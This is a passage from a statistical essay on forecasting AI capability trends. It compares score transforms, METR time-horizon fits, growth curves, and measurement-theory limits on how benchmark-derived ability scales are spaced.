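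The mechanism also supports using the log failure rate for tests of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the number of steps that a model with per-step accuracy q can complete with probability s as ln(s)/ln(q). With a 50% chance of success, a model with 90% accuracy per step can complete about 7 steps, one with 99% about 69, and one with 99.9% about 693. Gains that look negligible on a benchmark of short questions can therefore multiply the length of the tasks that a model can finish. This is a reason to use the log scale, but qⁿ doesn't imply that developers will keep reducing the error rate at the same pace, so a forecaster needs a separate reason to extend the line.

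To confirm the mechanism, researchers have to check that the chance of a mistake stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, telling them which word to look up at each turn, and asking them to keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of those tested without step-by-step reasoning fell below 50% within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns declined along the way.

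They then inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns. Models made more errors at turn 100 when their history contained more errors, and this was true of larger models too. Models that reason before answering didn't show this effect. Mistakes were therefore not independent in the ordinary models, and the simple law may describe reasoning models better.

A good fit to overall success rates can hide such a failure. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the number of steps in four kinds of synthetic task and found that qⁿ described the decline better than a straight line or a sudden cliff in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But on long tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, whereas qⁿ assumes it stays constant. The models were mostly small or old, so we can infer little about current systems from these results,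 but they show why the shape of the overall curve is weak evidence for the mechanism.

On METR's tasks, the overall success rate falls more gradually with task length than the law predicts. A constant failure rate implies that the horizon at 80% success is 0.32 times the horizon at 50%, or about three times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord compared an 80% horizon of 15 minutes with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and judged the difference from 0.32 to be within the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

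Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, revised his view in February 2026. He was persuaded by Gus Hamilton's fits of a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the task's length, s sets the scale, and k describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k = 1 and falls if k is below 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models and were 0.37 for people. The implied transform barely changes, because taking logarithms twice gives k(log s − log t). A steady doubling of s therefore still produces a straight line on the log-log scale if successive models share the same k, and Ord reports that k has changed little as models improved. So the transform may be sound even if the original reason for it is wrong.

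Hamilton's curves suggest that models become less likely to fail as they proceed through a task, but the pattern could instead come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord had warned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of surviving each hour of a hard one, and that half the tasks of every length are easy. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, where a single constant rate would give 25%. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall with length because almost all the two-hour successes come from easy tasks.

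Zhao proves that METR's kind of curve can't rule out such a mixture unless its slope is steep, and proposes a test that uses repeated runs. In the example, the chance that two separate attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%, which is also the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. The match is exact for any mixture of constant failure rates, as long as tasks of different lengths contain the same mix. If the failure rate falls during a task, requiring two successes is equivalent to making the task more than twice as long. If the failure rate rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long.

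In METR's published runs, no model's 95% interval lay entirely above one doubling, so the test gave no support to a falling failure rate. In the older of two data releases, the intervals for all five of the most capable models lay below one doubling. In the newer release, nine out of ten did, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose lengths came from timing people. Zhao is the preprint's only author and used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code. The analysis also depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. One is that a long task behaves like a short task of the same kind that goes on for longer. Zhao proposes stopping the same tasks at several lengths and running each version repeatedly, which would distinguish a failure rate that changes during a task from differences in difficulty between tasks.

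### The law of technological substitution

The mechanisms so far explain how pass rates depend on ability, and leave open how ability changes over time. In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry proposed a law that deals with time directly. They studied how new products displace old ones, as synthetic fibres displaced natural ones and detergents displaced soap. If f is the new product's share of the market, they assumed that

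df/dt = b·f·(1 − f)

The new product's share, f, grows at a rate proportional to both f and the remaining share, 1 − f. Dividing this rate by f(1 − f) gives the rate of change of the logit, which is the constant b. The Fisher–Pry transform is therefore the logit, or equivalently f/(1 − f) on a logarithmic axis, and the law predicts that the transformed share follows a straight line in time. With b = 2.2 a year, the new product goes from 10% of the market to 90% in two years.

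If the law applied to a benchmark, solving some items would help to solve the rest, perhaps because developers reuse the methods and training data that worked. An S-shaped curve of scores over time can't confirm this, because a bell-shaped spread of item difficulty also produces one. A developer could test the mechanism by training otherwise identical models on verified solutions to 10%, 20% and 40% of a benchmark's items and tracking which of the remaining items they solve. Under the law, the chance that a given unsolved item is solved in the next month should double each time the percentage doubles. If that chance depends on the item's difficulty and not on how many other items the developer has solved, the S-curve comes from the spread of difficulty.

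The law also may not carry over to benchmarks, because market shares are fractions of a natural total, such as all the fibre sold in a year, whereas designers choose how many items a benchmark has. Suppose pass rates in successive years are 10%, 50% and 90%, which form a straight line on the logit scale, and the designers then double the benchmark by adding items that every model passes. The same models now score 55%, 75% and 95%. The yearly gains, which were both 2.2 logits, become 0.9 and 1.8, so the straight trend becomes an accelerating one.

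## Comparing rival transforms on the same scores

When no mechanism gives a reason to prefer one transform, a forecaster can fit a straight line in time to the same scores under each of several transforms, then use each transform's inverse to convert its line back into a curve of predicted pass rates. The curves are all in the same units, so the forecaster can compare how closely they match the scores, and then compare when they reach the threshold.

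For items that a model either passes or fails, the usual measure of fit is the likelihood, the probability that a curve assigns to the results that actually occurred. If a model passed k of n items and the curve predicts a pass rate of p, the model adds

k·log p + (n − k)·log(1 − p)

to the logarithm of the likelihood. The forecaster sets the slope and height of each line to make the total over all models as large as possible. A transform with an extra adjustable parameter will usually reach a higher total just because it is more flexible, so it is fairer to score such a transform on results that the forecaster left out of the fit.

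### Five scores and four lines

Suppose the best models of five successive years passed 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88% of a benchmark's items. On the logit scale, these scores rise by almost exactly 1 a year. The table gives the pass rates that the best-fitting line predicts under each of four transforms. The last two columns give how many years after the middle year each line reaches 99% and 99.9%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Years to 99% | Years to 99.9% |
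|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | | |
| Logit | 12.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 73.0 | 88.0 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Probit | 11.7 | 27.6 | 50.0 | 72.4 | 88.3 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Complementary log-log | 15.2 | 27.4 | 46.3 | 70.1 | 90.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Clipped linear | 11.2 | 30.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 | 88.8 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The probit line rises by about 0.595 a year and stays within 0.6 points of every score. It looks the same as the logit line on a chart of pass rates, but it reaches 99% about eight months earlier and 99.9% almost two years earlier, and the gap keeps growing. The logit line reaches a failure rate of one in a million after 13.9 years, while the probit line reaches it after 8.0.

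The gap grows because the two transforms imply different declines in the failure rate near the ceiling. A steady rise in logits divides the failure rate there by about 2.7 every year. A steady rise in probits divides it by a number that grows each year, from about 3 between the fifth and sixth years to about 6 between the seventh and eighth. The five scores contain almost no information about which pattern is right, since even the best model fails 12% of the items.

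More items would help, but many thousands would be needed. If the logit is the right transform and each model's results on different items are independent, the logit line has only a 55% chance of fitting better than the probit line when every model attempts 100 items. That chance rises to 65% with 1,000 items, 84% with 7,000, and 95% with about 19,000. Chambers and Cox also found in 1967 that separating the logit from the probit requires very large samples and some pass rates close to 0% or 100%. Real models scatter around their trend by more than 0.6 points, so a forecaster would need many more models as well.

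The complementary log-log is much easier to rule out. On its scale the yearly gains shrink from 0.90 to 0.79, 0.64 and 0.48, so the line visibly bends, and a comparison with about 160 items per model has the same 84% chance of favoring the logit. For the clipped linear scale, reaching that chance takes about 280 items per model. Comparing fits can rule out transforms with the wrong overall shape, but with a benchmark of a few hundred items, several transforms will usually remain plausible.

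The remaining transforms agree over part of the range. All four lines in the table put the 80% crossing within two months of one another, and the logit and probit lines are about two months apart at 95%. This suggests that rival transforms support a forecast only in the range where they agree. The five scores can support a date for 80%, whichever transform is right, but not for 99.9%, however well a line fits.

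### Safe doses in toxicology

Toxicologists face the same problem when they look for safe doses of a harmful substance. An experiment on a few hundred animals can detect only doses that harm a noticeable share of them, while a regulator may want a dose that harms fewer than one in a million. The regulator has to extrapolate from the experiment using one of several standard curves. The table compares three of them, with doses as fractions of the dose that harms half the animals. The figures are illustrative and calculated from the formulas. The probit and logit curves use the logarithm of the dose. The one-hit curve assumes that a single event in the body, such as damage to one gene, is enough to cause the harm.

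| Dose | Probit | Logit | One-hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 30.9% | 30.4% | 29.3% |
| 1/4 | 15.9% | 16.0% | 15.9% |
| 1/8 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| 1/100 | 0.045% | 0.40% | 0.69% |
| Dose that harms one in a million | 1/730 | 1/104,000 | 1/693,000 |

Between a dose of 1/8 and a dose of 1, the curves are never more than 2 points apart. With 100 animals at each dose, chance alone moves the results by up to 5 points, so the experiment can't distinguish the curves. But the safe dose is about 950 times smaller on the one-hit curve than on the probit curve. A regulator can use the most cautious curve. Someone forecasting dangerous AI capabilities could likewise plan for the earliest date given by any transform the scores don't rule out.

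### Why R² can't choose the transform

Published trends often come with an R² value, but Scott and Wild (1991), in *Transformations and R^2*, warned against choosing the transform with the highest one. They gave a real example in which two models were identical for all practical purposes but had very different R² values on their transformed scales.

R² compares the squared errors with the total spread of the scores, and a transform changes both, because an error counts for more where the scale is stretched. R² values from different scales therefore measure different things. In the worked example, lines fitted by least squares have an R² of 1.000 on the logit scale, 0.9997 on the probit scale, 0.994 on the clipped linear scale and 0.986 on the complementary log-log scale. All four fits would look excellent in a published chart, but the dates at which they reach 99% differ by about two years.

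R² also depends on how much of the trend a chart covers. University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* shows with simulated data that narrowing the range of the horizontal variable can lower R² from 0.94 to 0.15 while the average squared error stays the same. A trend from 2019 to 2025, with horizons ranging from seconds to hours, will have a high R² on almost any sensible scale.

The University of Auckland warns that spreadsheets and graphing calculators use the transformed data to calculate the r² they print for exponential and power curves. Comparing that r² with a straight line's means comparing errors in logarithms with errors in the original units. Converting every curve back to the original units before measuring its errors avoids this problem, though *Transformations, regression geometry and R2* notes that statisticians have proposed several versions of R² even for that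 purpose.

### The cost of letting the data choose

A forecaster can also treat the transform as something to estimate. Box and Cox (1964), in *An Analysis of Transformations*, showed how to do this by likelihood, and the method usually uses their family of power transforms:

(y^λ − 1)/λ

Here y is a positive measurement, such as a time horizon. Setting λ = 1 keeps the spacing of the measurements, λ = 1/2 gives a square root, and the transform approaches the logarithm as λ approaches 0. The method assumes that on some scale in the family the data follow a straight line with bell-shaped scatter of constant width, and it picks the λ with the highest likelihood under that assumption.

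The likelihoods need a correction for units. Errors are smaller numbers on a log scale than in minutes, so an uncorrected comparison could favour the logarithm regardless of the data. *The Box-Cox Transformation* (Atkinson, Riani and Corbellini, 2021) describes the standard correction, which divides the transformed values by ẏ^(λ − 1), where ẏ is the geometric mean of the measurements. For the logarithm, λ is 0, so this means multiplying by ẏ. If a series of horizons has a geometric mean of 30 minutes, an error of 0.1 in natural logarithms counts as 3 minutes. Pass-and-fail data don't need the correction, because every curve predicts the same quantity, the chance of a pass.

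Even good data may leave λ uncertain. Atkinson and colleagues analysed the illness scores of 53 psychiatric patients and estimated λ at 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.40. The estimate is close to 0, which corresponds to the logarithm, but the interval also includes 1/3, the cube root. For time horizons, a straight line on a log scale means exponential growth, while one on a cube-root scale means growth with the cube of time, which is far slower in the long run.

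Statisticians disagreed about how much this uncertainty matters. In 1981 Peter Bickel and Kjell Doksum argued that estimating λ often makes the slope of the line much less precise, because a small change in λ goes with a large change in the slope. Carroll and Ruppert (1981), in *On prediction and the power transformation family*, gave an example with 20 observations where the logarithm was the right transform. Estimating λ made the variance of the slope nearly eight times what it would have been if λ were known.

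Box and Cox (1981), in *An Analysis of Transformations Revisited, Rebutted*, called this conclusion "qualitatively obvious" and "scientifically irrelevant". They imagined two groups of measurements, one near 995 and the other near 1,005. The difference is about 10 in the original units and about 0.00001 in reciprocals. Over so narrow a range, each scale is almost a linear function of the other, so the data can't show which is better, and the estimated difference could be almost any number. But anyone reporting a difference should state its scale, and on a stated scale the difference is quite precise. Hinkley and Runger (1984), in *The analysis of transformed data*, sided with Box and Cox.

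This reply works well for slopes, because a rate of AI progress of 0.595 a year has no meaning without its unit, which here is probits. It works less well for dates. The date on which models pass 99% of the items doesn't depend on the units of any scale, yet the predicted date moved by eight months when the transform changed.

For this reason, Carroll and Ruppert looked at predictions in the original units. They found that estimating λ raises the average squared error of a straight-line prediction by at most about half, much less than the eightfold increase for the slope. Errors in λ and in the slope largely cancel, as they do for the logit and probit lines between 12% and 88%. But their result assumes that the new points come from the same range as the old ones. A capability forecast extends a line beyond its data, where the errors stop cancelling.

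### Four growth curves for METR's data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compares four growth curves on METR's results. Moss estimated an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task, and let ability grow over time along a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law or an S-curve with a ceiling. In his model, a straight line in ability means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. He scored each curve by how well it should predict unseen results. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points on a logarithmic scale, which he treats as a tie.

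The curves are similar over past dates, but their forecasts differ. The table gives the average dates on which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals. Moss used 125 years because he links it to a threshold for automated coding in AI Futures' forecasts.

| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
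| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates 10 months apart for the nearer threshold and 31 months apart for the farther one. Each interval covers only the uncertainty within its own curve, so a reader who saw just one row would badly underestimate how uncertain the date is. Moss adds that these intervals are too narrow because he treated the human working times as exact.

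Choosing a growth curve on a fixed scale is equivalent to choosing a transform that makes the curve a straight line. Suppose the horizon has doubled 0, 1, 4 and 9 times after 0, 1, 2 and 3 years. The series is a quadratic curve on a logarithmic axis, but a straight line on an axis that shows the square root of the number of doublings, where the values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The logit similarly straightens a logistic S-curve. Moss's tie between growth curves is therefore also a tie between transforms, so METR's data don't single out the logarithm as the scale on which progress is straight.

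A member of METR's staff replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier trend. They guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. A longer series is a useful test because curves that agree over a short range often separate over a longer one. Moss refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their scores were even closer, within about 3 points.

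In the longer series, models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet put a visible kink in the trend, which none of the smooth curves follows well. In a follow-up, Korenblit fitted two straight lines joined at a bend. The fit placed the bend in early 2024, with a slope of 0.41 before it and 3.14 after. The early data are therefore evidence against a constant rate over the whole period, but they don't show which of the smooth curves will describe the next few years. For that reason, Moss prefers to leave the early data out of a forecast.

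### Other success curves for the time horizon

Moss varied the curve that ability follows over time. METR also has to choose a curve before it can plot any horizons, to turn each model's passes and failures into a single task length. It normally uses the logistic. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried eleven alternatives, including the Weibull, curves with much thicker tails, and smoothing methods that assume no formula.

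The study focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the end of the task suite and so depended most on the assumptions. Its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of these methods lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

Both changes come from the easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and a likelihood fit heavily penalizes failures that the curve treats as very unlikely. Flattening the whole curve reduces this penalty, but it also moves the 50% point towards longer tasks and the 80% point towards shorter ones. The METR researcher demonstrated this by changing every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the estimated 50% horizon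 fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

The researcher left out one family of similar tasks at a time and used each curve to predict the results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Most of the other logistic versions, the Weibull and one of the smoothing methods did almost as well. As in the worked example, held-out results could rule out the worst curves but left several good candidates.

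A factor of 1.5 is about 0.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, shifting the whole series by that much would move a crossing date by a little over two months, far less than the gap between Moss's straight line and his quadratic. But the alternatives mostly lower the latest models' horizons and leave earlier ones nearly unchanged, so they also make recent growth look slower. METR's March 2026 correction of a fitting mistake had the same pattern, with cuts of up to 20% for recent models and smaller effects on the 50% horizons of earlier ones.

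The small number of long tasks limits what any of these comparisons can settle. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that frontier models' horizons rose through the range of 1 to 4 hours in 2025, where METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In its March study, METR regards the selection of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Excluding just the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7.

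Errors in the human times can also make the curves disagree. The researcher added artificial noise to the task lengths and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with error-free lengths. For Opus 4.6, this gave 7 hours 38 minutes with the standard logistic, 7 hours 51 minutes with the shared slope and 6 hours 49 minutes with the Weibull. The three estimates had been much further apart before the adjustment. The researcher stresses that the method is very uncertain. The three curves also use the same tasks and noise assumptions, so their agreement doesn't show that all are right.

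The differences grow at higher success rates. Moss defines a model's horizon either on tasks of average difficulty for their length or on randomly drawn tasks, some of which are much harder. The two horizons are equal at 50% success. At 80%, a METR staff member estimated them from Moss's charts at about 110 minutes and 5 minutes, respectively, for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. Moss says the choice of definition moves forecasts by no more than about a year, but his straight-line trend reaches a one-month horizon in February 2029 by one definition and 20 months later, in October 2030, by the other.

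Nguyen and Fithian went further than METR's study by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with human working time, using one flexible curve for all models. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both their methods beat the shared-slope logistic on all twelve accuracy measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the fitted curves nearly coincide.

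They don't dispute the exponential trend, and one of their results supports it. Besides horizons, their method gives each AI model an ability on a unitless scale, and after simple rescaling these abilities almost exactly reproduce METR's published horizons. So the logarithmic series doesn't depend on taking human times at face value, as long as we read it as a series of abilities. But they warn that the relation between working time and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than the present maximum of about 30 hours. Difficulty could level off or rise steeply there, and comparing curves on the existing tasks wouldn't reveal it.

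### A sigmoid in place of an exponential

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid, an S-curve with a ceiling, to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, is 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

They measured these errors on the horizons themselves, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms. A 10% error is half a minute on a 5-minute horizon and 16 minutes on a 160-minute horizon. After squaring, the second error counts 1,024 times as much as the first, although the two are equal on a logarithmic scale. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and it favours a curve fitted by that same measure.

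The method of fitting also strongly affects the errors in the paper. Ge and colleagues tried an exponential version of a model with separate terms for base and reasoning abilities. METR's curve is a special case of this model, so with the right settings the model could have had an error of 340 or less. Its error was 2,875 because they fitted it to individual passes and failures but measured its error on the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They present slowing growth as a plausible alternative and don't claim to have refuted the exponential.

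Their preferred model multiplies a sigmoid for base abilities by a term that contains a second sigmoid, for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so data from before that date could hardly distinguish the two. The single sigmoid conflicted with the data sooner. A sigmoid gains fewer minutes each month after its inflection point, but on METR's standard estimates, the frontier gained about seven hours in the three months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, more than in all the years before.

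## Testing one transform across many items and benchmarks

Some transform will always straighten a single benchmark's rising series of scores. Scores from several benchmarks that share the same models are harder to fit, because one transform has to account for all of them at once. For example, three models and three benchmarks give nine scores. A logit scale that assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty has five adjustable numbers (six, less one because adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing). The scores can therefore depart from the scale's predictions in four independent ways, so the scale can fail this test. The test doesn't require the models' release dates.

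### Equal spacing without a formula

Suppose three models attempt an easy, a middling and a hard benchmark, with these pass rates:

| | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Model B | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Model C | 88% | 73% | 50% |

Assume that each score depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, through one link function that all three benchmarks share. The link can have any shape as long as it is strictly increasing, so equal scores mean equal gaps. Write A, B and C for the abilities and E, M and H for the difficulties. Two pairs of matching scores then settle the spacing:

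- A on Easy and B on Middle both score 50%, so A − E = B − M, which gives B − A = M − E.
- B on Easy and C on Middle both score 73%, so B − E = C − M, which gives C − B = M − E.

So B − A = C − B, and model B lies halfway between the other two. This holds for the logit, the probit and every other increasing link, including asymmetric ones. If developers released the three models a year apart, ability rose in a straight line over those two years, whichever transform is used.

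The scores could also have contradicted the assumption. If it holds, the matching 73s and matching 27s mean that C must score the same on Hard as A does on Easy. If C had scored 45% on Hard, no increasing link would have fitted the table.

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published the general theory, conjoint measurement, in 1964. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021) explains that it was a reaction to Norman Campbell and a British scientific committee on which he was influential. They held that proper measurement requires a way of physically adding quantities, such as laying two rods end to end. Nobody can do that with two people's abilities, so in their view psychologists could not measure ability. Luce and Tukey showed that a table of ordered results, with people in the rows and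 tasks in the columns, can support an interval scale without physical addition.

Their main testable condition is double cancellation. In the table above, it requires the following:

If C on Middle ≥ B on Easy, and B on Hard ≥ A on Middle, then C on Hard ≥ A on Easy.

If you write each score as a gap and add the first two inequalities, B and M cancel, which gives the condition its name. The condition must hold for every choice of three models and three benchmarks. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019), which applies the same mathematics to people's preferences, notes that an additive scale is impossible without this condition, whatever else one assumes.

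Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because larger tables have to satisfy further conditions. Real scores also seldom match exactly, so they only put bounds on the spacing. If B had scored 55% on Middle, the step from A to B would have been larger than the step from B to C, but the table wouldn't show by how much. More benchmarks of intermediate difficulty would tighten the bounds. Chance can also produce a mismatch. On benchmarks of 1,000 items, a score of 45% where the theory requires 50% is only about 2.2 standard errors off.

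### What slopes and separate curves take away

The ECI's equation is looser than the one in this proof because each benchmark also has its own slope. With slopes, the same nine scores no longer determine the spacing. Suppose the models' abilities are 0, 1 and 3, so that the second step is twice the first, and the benchmarks have difficulties of −0.75, −0.5 and 0 and slopes of 4, 2 and 1. The table shows the slope times the gap, followed by the pass rate the link assigns to it.

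| | Easy (slope 4) | Middle (slope 2) | Hard (slope 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (0) | 3 → 50% | 1 → 27% | 0 → 12% |
| Model B (1) | 7 → 73% | 3 → 50% | 1 → 27% |
| Model C (3) | 15 → 88% | 7 → 73% | 3 → 50% |

Each value maps to one pass rate, and higher values map to higher pass rates, so this is a valid link function. It reproduces all nine scores exactly. But progress that was steady under the earlier choice of slopes and link now doubles its pace, and other choices would make it triple or halve.

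A forecaster can rule out these alternatives by assuming a link that is symmetrical around 50%, such as the logistic. Model A is then as far below the Middle benchmark's difficulty as model C is above it, so B is again halfway between them. But this equal spacing depends on the assumed symmetry. Adding benchmarks whose slopes vary independently of their difficulty can also narrow the choice of link, provided that all the benchmarks share one curve.

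If every benchmark can have a curve of its own, only the order of the models is left. Let F_j be the curve for benchmark j, so that a model of ability C scores F_j(C). Take any strictly increasing function h and define

C′ = h(C) and F′_j(x) = F_j(h⁻¹(x))

Then

F′_j(C′) = F_j(h⁻¹(h(C))) = F_j(C)

Every predicted score is unchanged, because the new curves compensate for any stretching of the ability scale by h, and they are still increasing. The test theorist Frederic Lord discussed this freedom in the ability scale in 1975. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies scales by the transformations that leave their structure intact. Here every increasing function does so, which makes the scale ordinal.

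Mokken scaling works within this limit because it requires only that people with more ability do at least as well on every item. An item that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones breaks even this rule. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes statistics in the same tradition for finding faulty items.

AI models often satisfy Mokken's rule. *Zipbench* (2026) examined 20 language models on each of four well-known benchmarks. Each model passed most items below some level of difficulty and few above it, and the items had roughly the same order of difficulty for every model. The models differed mainly in where their success dropped off. This is good evidence for a common ranking of models and items, but the rule doesn't determine how far apart they are.

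Lewis mentions a curious consequence, which he takes from the psychologist Joel Michell. If the drop-off were perfectly sharp, so that each model passed every item up to its limit and failed every item beyond it, the results would contain no information about distance. We would learn that one model passes the ten easiest items and another only nine, but not how much harder the tenth item is than the ninth. The intervals on an ability scale come partly from models' inconsistency, because the link function converts chances of success into distances. Lewis adds that this may be less of a paradox than it seems, since a probability carries more information than a pass or fail.

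### Growth scales in schools

Test publishers have struggled with the same problem for decades. Pupils in different grades take different tests, so publishers link neighbouring grades through shared questions or shared pupils and place all the grades on one "vertical scale". The ECI joins easy benchmarks to hard ones in much the same way.

In 1986 Wendy Yen compared two ways of building such a scale. L. L. Thurstone's older method assumes that ability in each grade follows a bell curve. The newer method uses item response theory, a family of models closely related to the ECI's equation, and assumes a shape for the curve relating ability to the chance of answering each question correctly. The spread between weaker and stronger pupils tended to widen from grade to grade on Thurstone's scales and to narrow on the newer ones. So the choice of method could affect whether pupils' growth seemed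 to speed up or slow down.

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang found the same sensitivity in 2013 when they applied order-preserving transforms to reading scores from two American surveys of young children. In one survey, plausible transforms reversed the apparent growth of the gap between Black and white children in the early school years, and in the other they greatly reduced that growth.

These researchers had far better data than anyone has on AI models. Lewis notes that a question bank for people may contain hundreds of items that thousands of people have attempted. The ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks. If decades of school testing haven't produced a growth curve that is independent of the method, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a few years of AI benchmarking have produced one.

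### Predicting scores left out of the fit

A forecaster who assumes a shared curve can test that assumption by setting some scores aside, estimating the abilities and difficulties from the rest, and comparing the predictions with the scores set aside. Suppose the forecaster removes model C's 88% on the easy benchmark from the table of nine scores. An additive fit to the other eight predicts 88% on the logit scale but 94% on raw pass rates. The logit fit therefore predicts the missing score better, and the comparison doesn't involve time.

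The pattern of the errors matters as well as their size. If the link has the wrong shape, predictions will be too high at some pass rates and too low at others, in the same way on every benchmark. If the benchmarks have different curves, the pattern will vary between benchmarks. Misfit that changes steadily with difficulty is the worst case for a trend line, because the scale may then be stretched more at the top than at the bottom, which would distort a forecaster's comparison of old progress with new. A good test therefore leaves out entire benchmarks at both ends of the difficulty range, estimates each one's difficulty and slope from some of the models, and predicts the other models' pass rates.

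Ho and colleagues ran a simpler version on their 1,324 scores. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the scores into ten parts and predicts each from the other nine. R² was 0.8641 for the logistic curve and 0.8683 for the clipped linear one. These values are comparable because both refer to pass rates, unlike R² values from differently transformed data. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both curves. The Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, was lower, and so better, for the logistic curve (−6,490 against −6,472). Both models have 253 parameters. The two measures disagree, so the data give no clear reason to prefer either curve.

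That tie provides only limited reassurance. The logistic and clipped linear curves are both symmetrical around 50%, so comparing them doesn't test for lopsidedness. Lopsidedness can matter, since in the nine-score example a lopsided link turned steady progress into accelerating progress. The comparison also covers predicted scores, not the frontier's trend, so it doesn't show how straight the line would be on the clipped linear scale.

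Ho and colleagues also refitted the scale to 100 random selections of the benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year (95% interval 0.43 to 0.64), close to the 0.55 from the full set. This is useful evidence that the trend doesn't come from a small group of benchmarks. But every refit used the logistic curve, so any distortion from that choice would appear in all 100. The trend could also bend and still have a stable average rate, since a series can rise by the same total amount along a straight line or a curve.

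They made a more targeted comparison between nine benchmarks on which AI companies had reported results and ten on which they had not. Companies have more reason to optimise their models for the first group. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on that group, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size. The two groups thus gave roughly the same average level of ability, but this is weak evidence about the spacing between models.

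The fit was uneven across individual benchmarks. The average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. When such a misfit reverses the order of two models, changing the link cannot fix it, because any increasing link keeps their order the same on all benchmarks.

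### Why good predictions don't establish equal steps

A scale can predict scores well and still have the wrong distances between its points, because relabelled versions of the scale make the same predictions. The exponential version of Ho and colleagues' scale is an example, but a much gentler relabelling is enough to change a conclusion about the speed of progress.

On the original scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Suppose we stretch the scale smoothly so that a small step near GPT-5 becomes twice as large as the same step near GPT-4. A frontier that rose steadily between them on the original scale would then rise twice as fast near GPT-5 as near GPT-4. Yet for models spread evenly over that range, the old and new values correlate at 0.996, so a chart of one against the other would look almost straight.

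The benchmark curves don't have to change much either. On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 90% takes the same gain in ability as going from 10% to 50%. On the stretched scale, the upper gain is about 1.4 times the lower one for a benchmark with an original slope of 4, and about 1.2 times for a slope of 8. The standard log-log transform is more lopsided, with a ratio of nearly 1.6. Changes in the benchmarks' slopes account for the rest of the stretch. Ruling out a doubling of pace therefore requires enough good data in the upper and lower parts of each benchmark's range to detect a modest lopsidedness.

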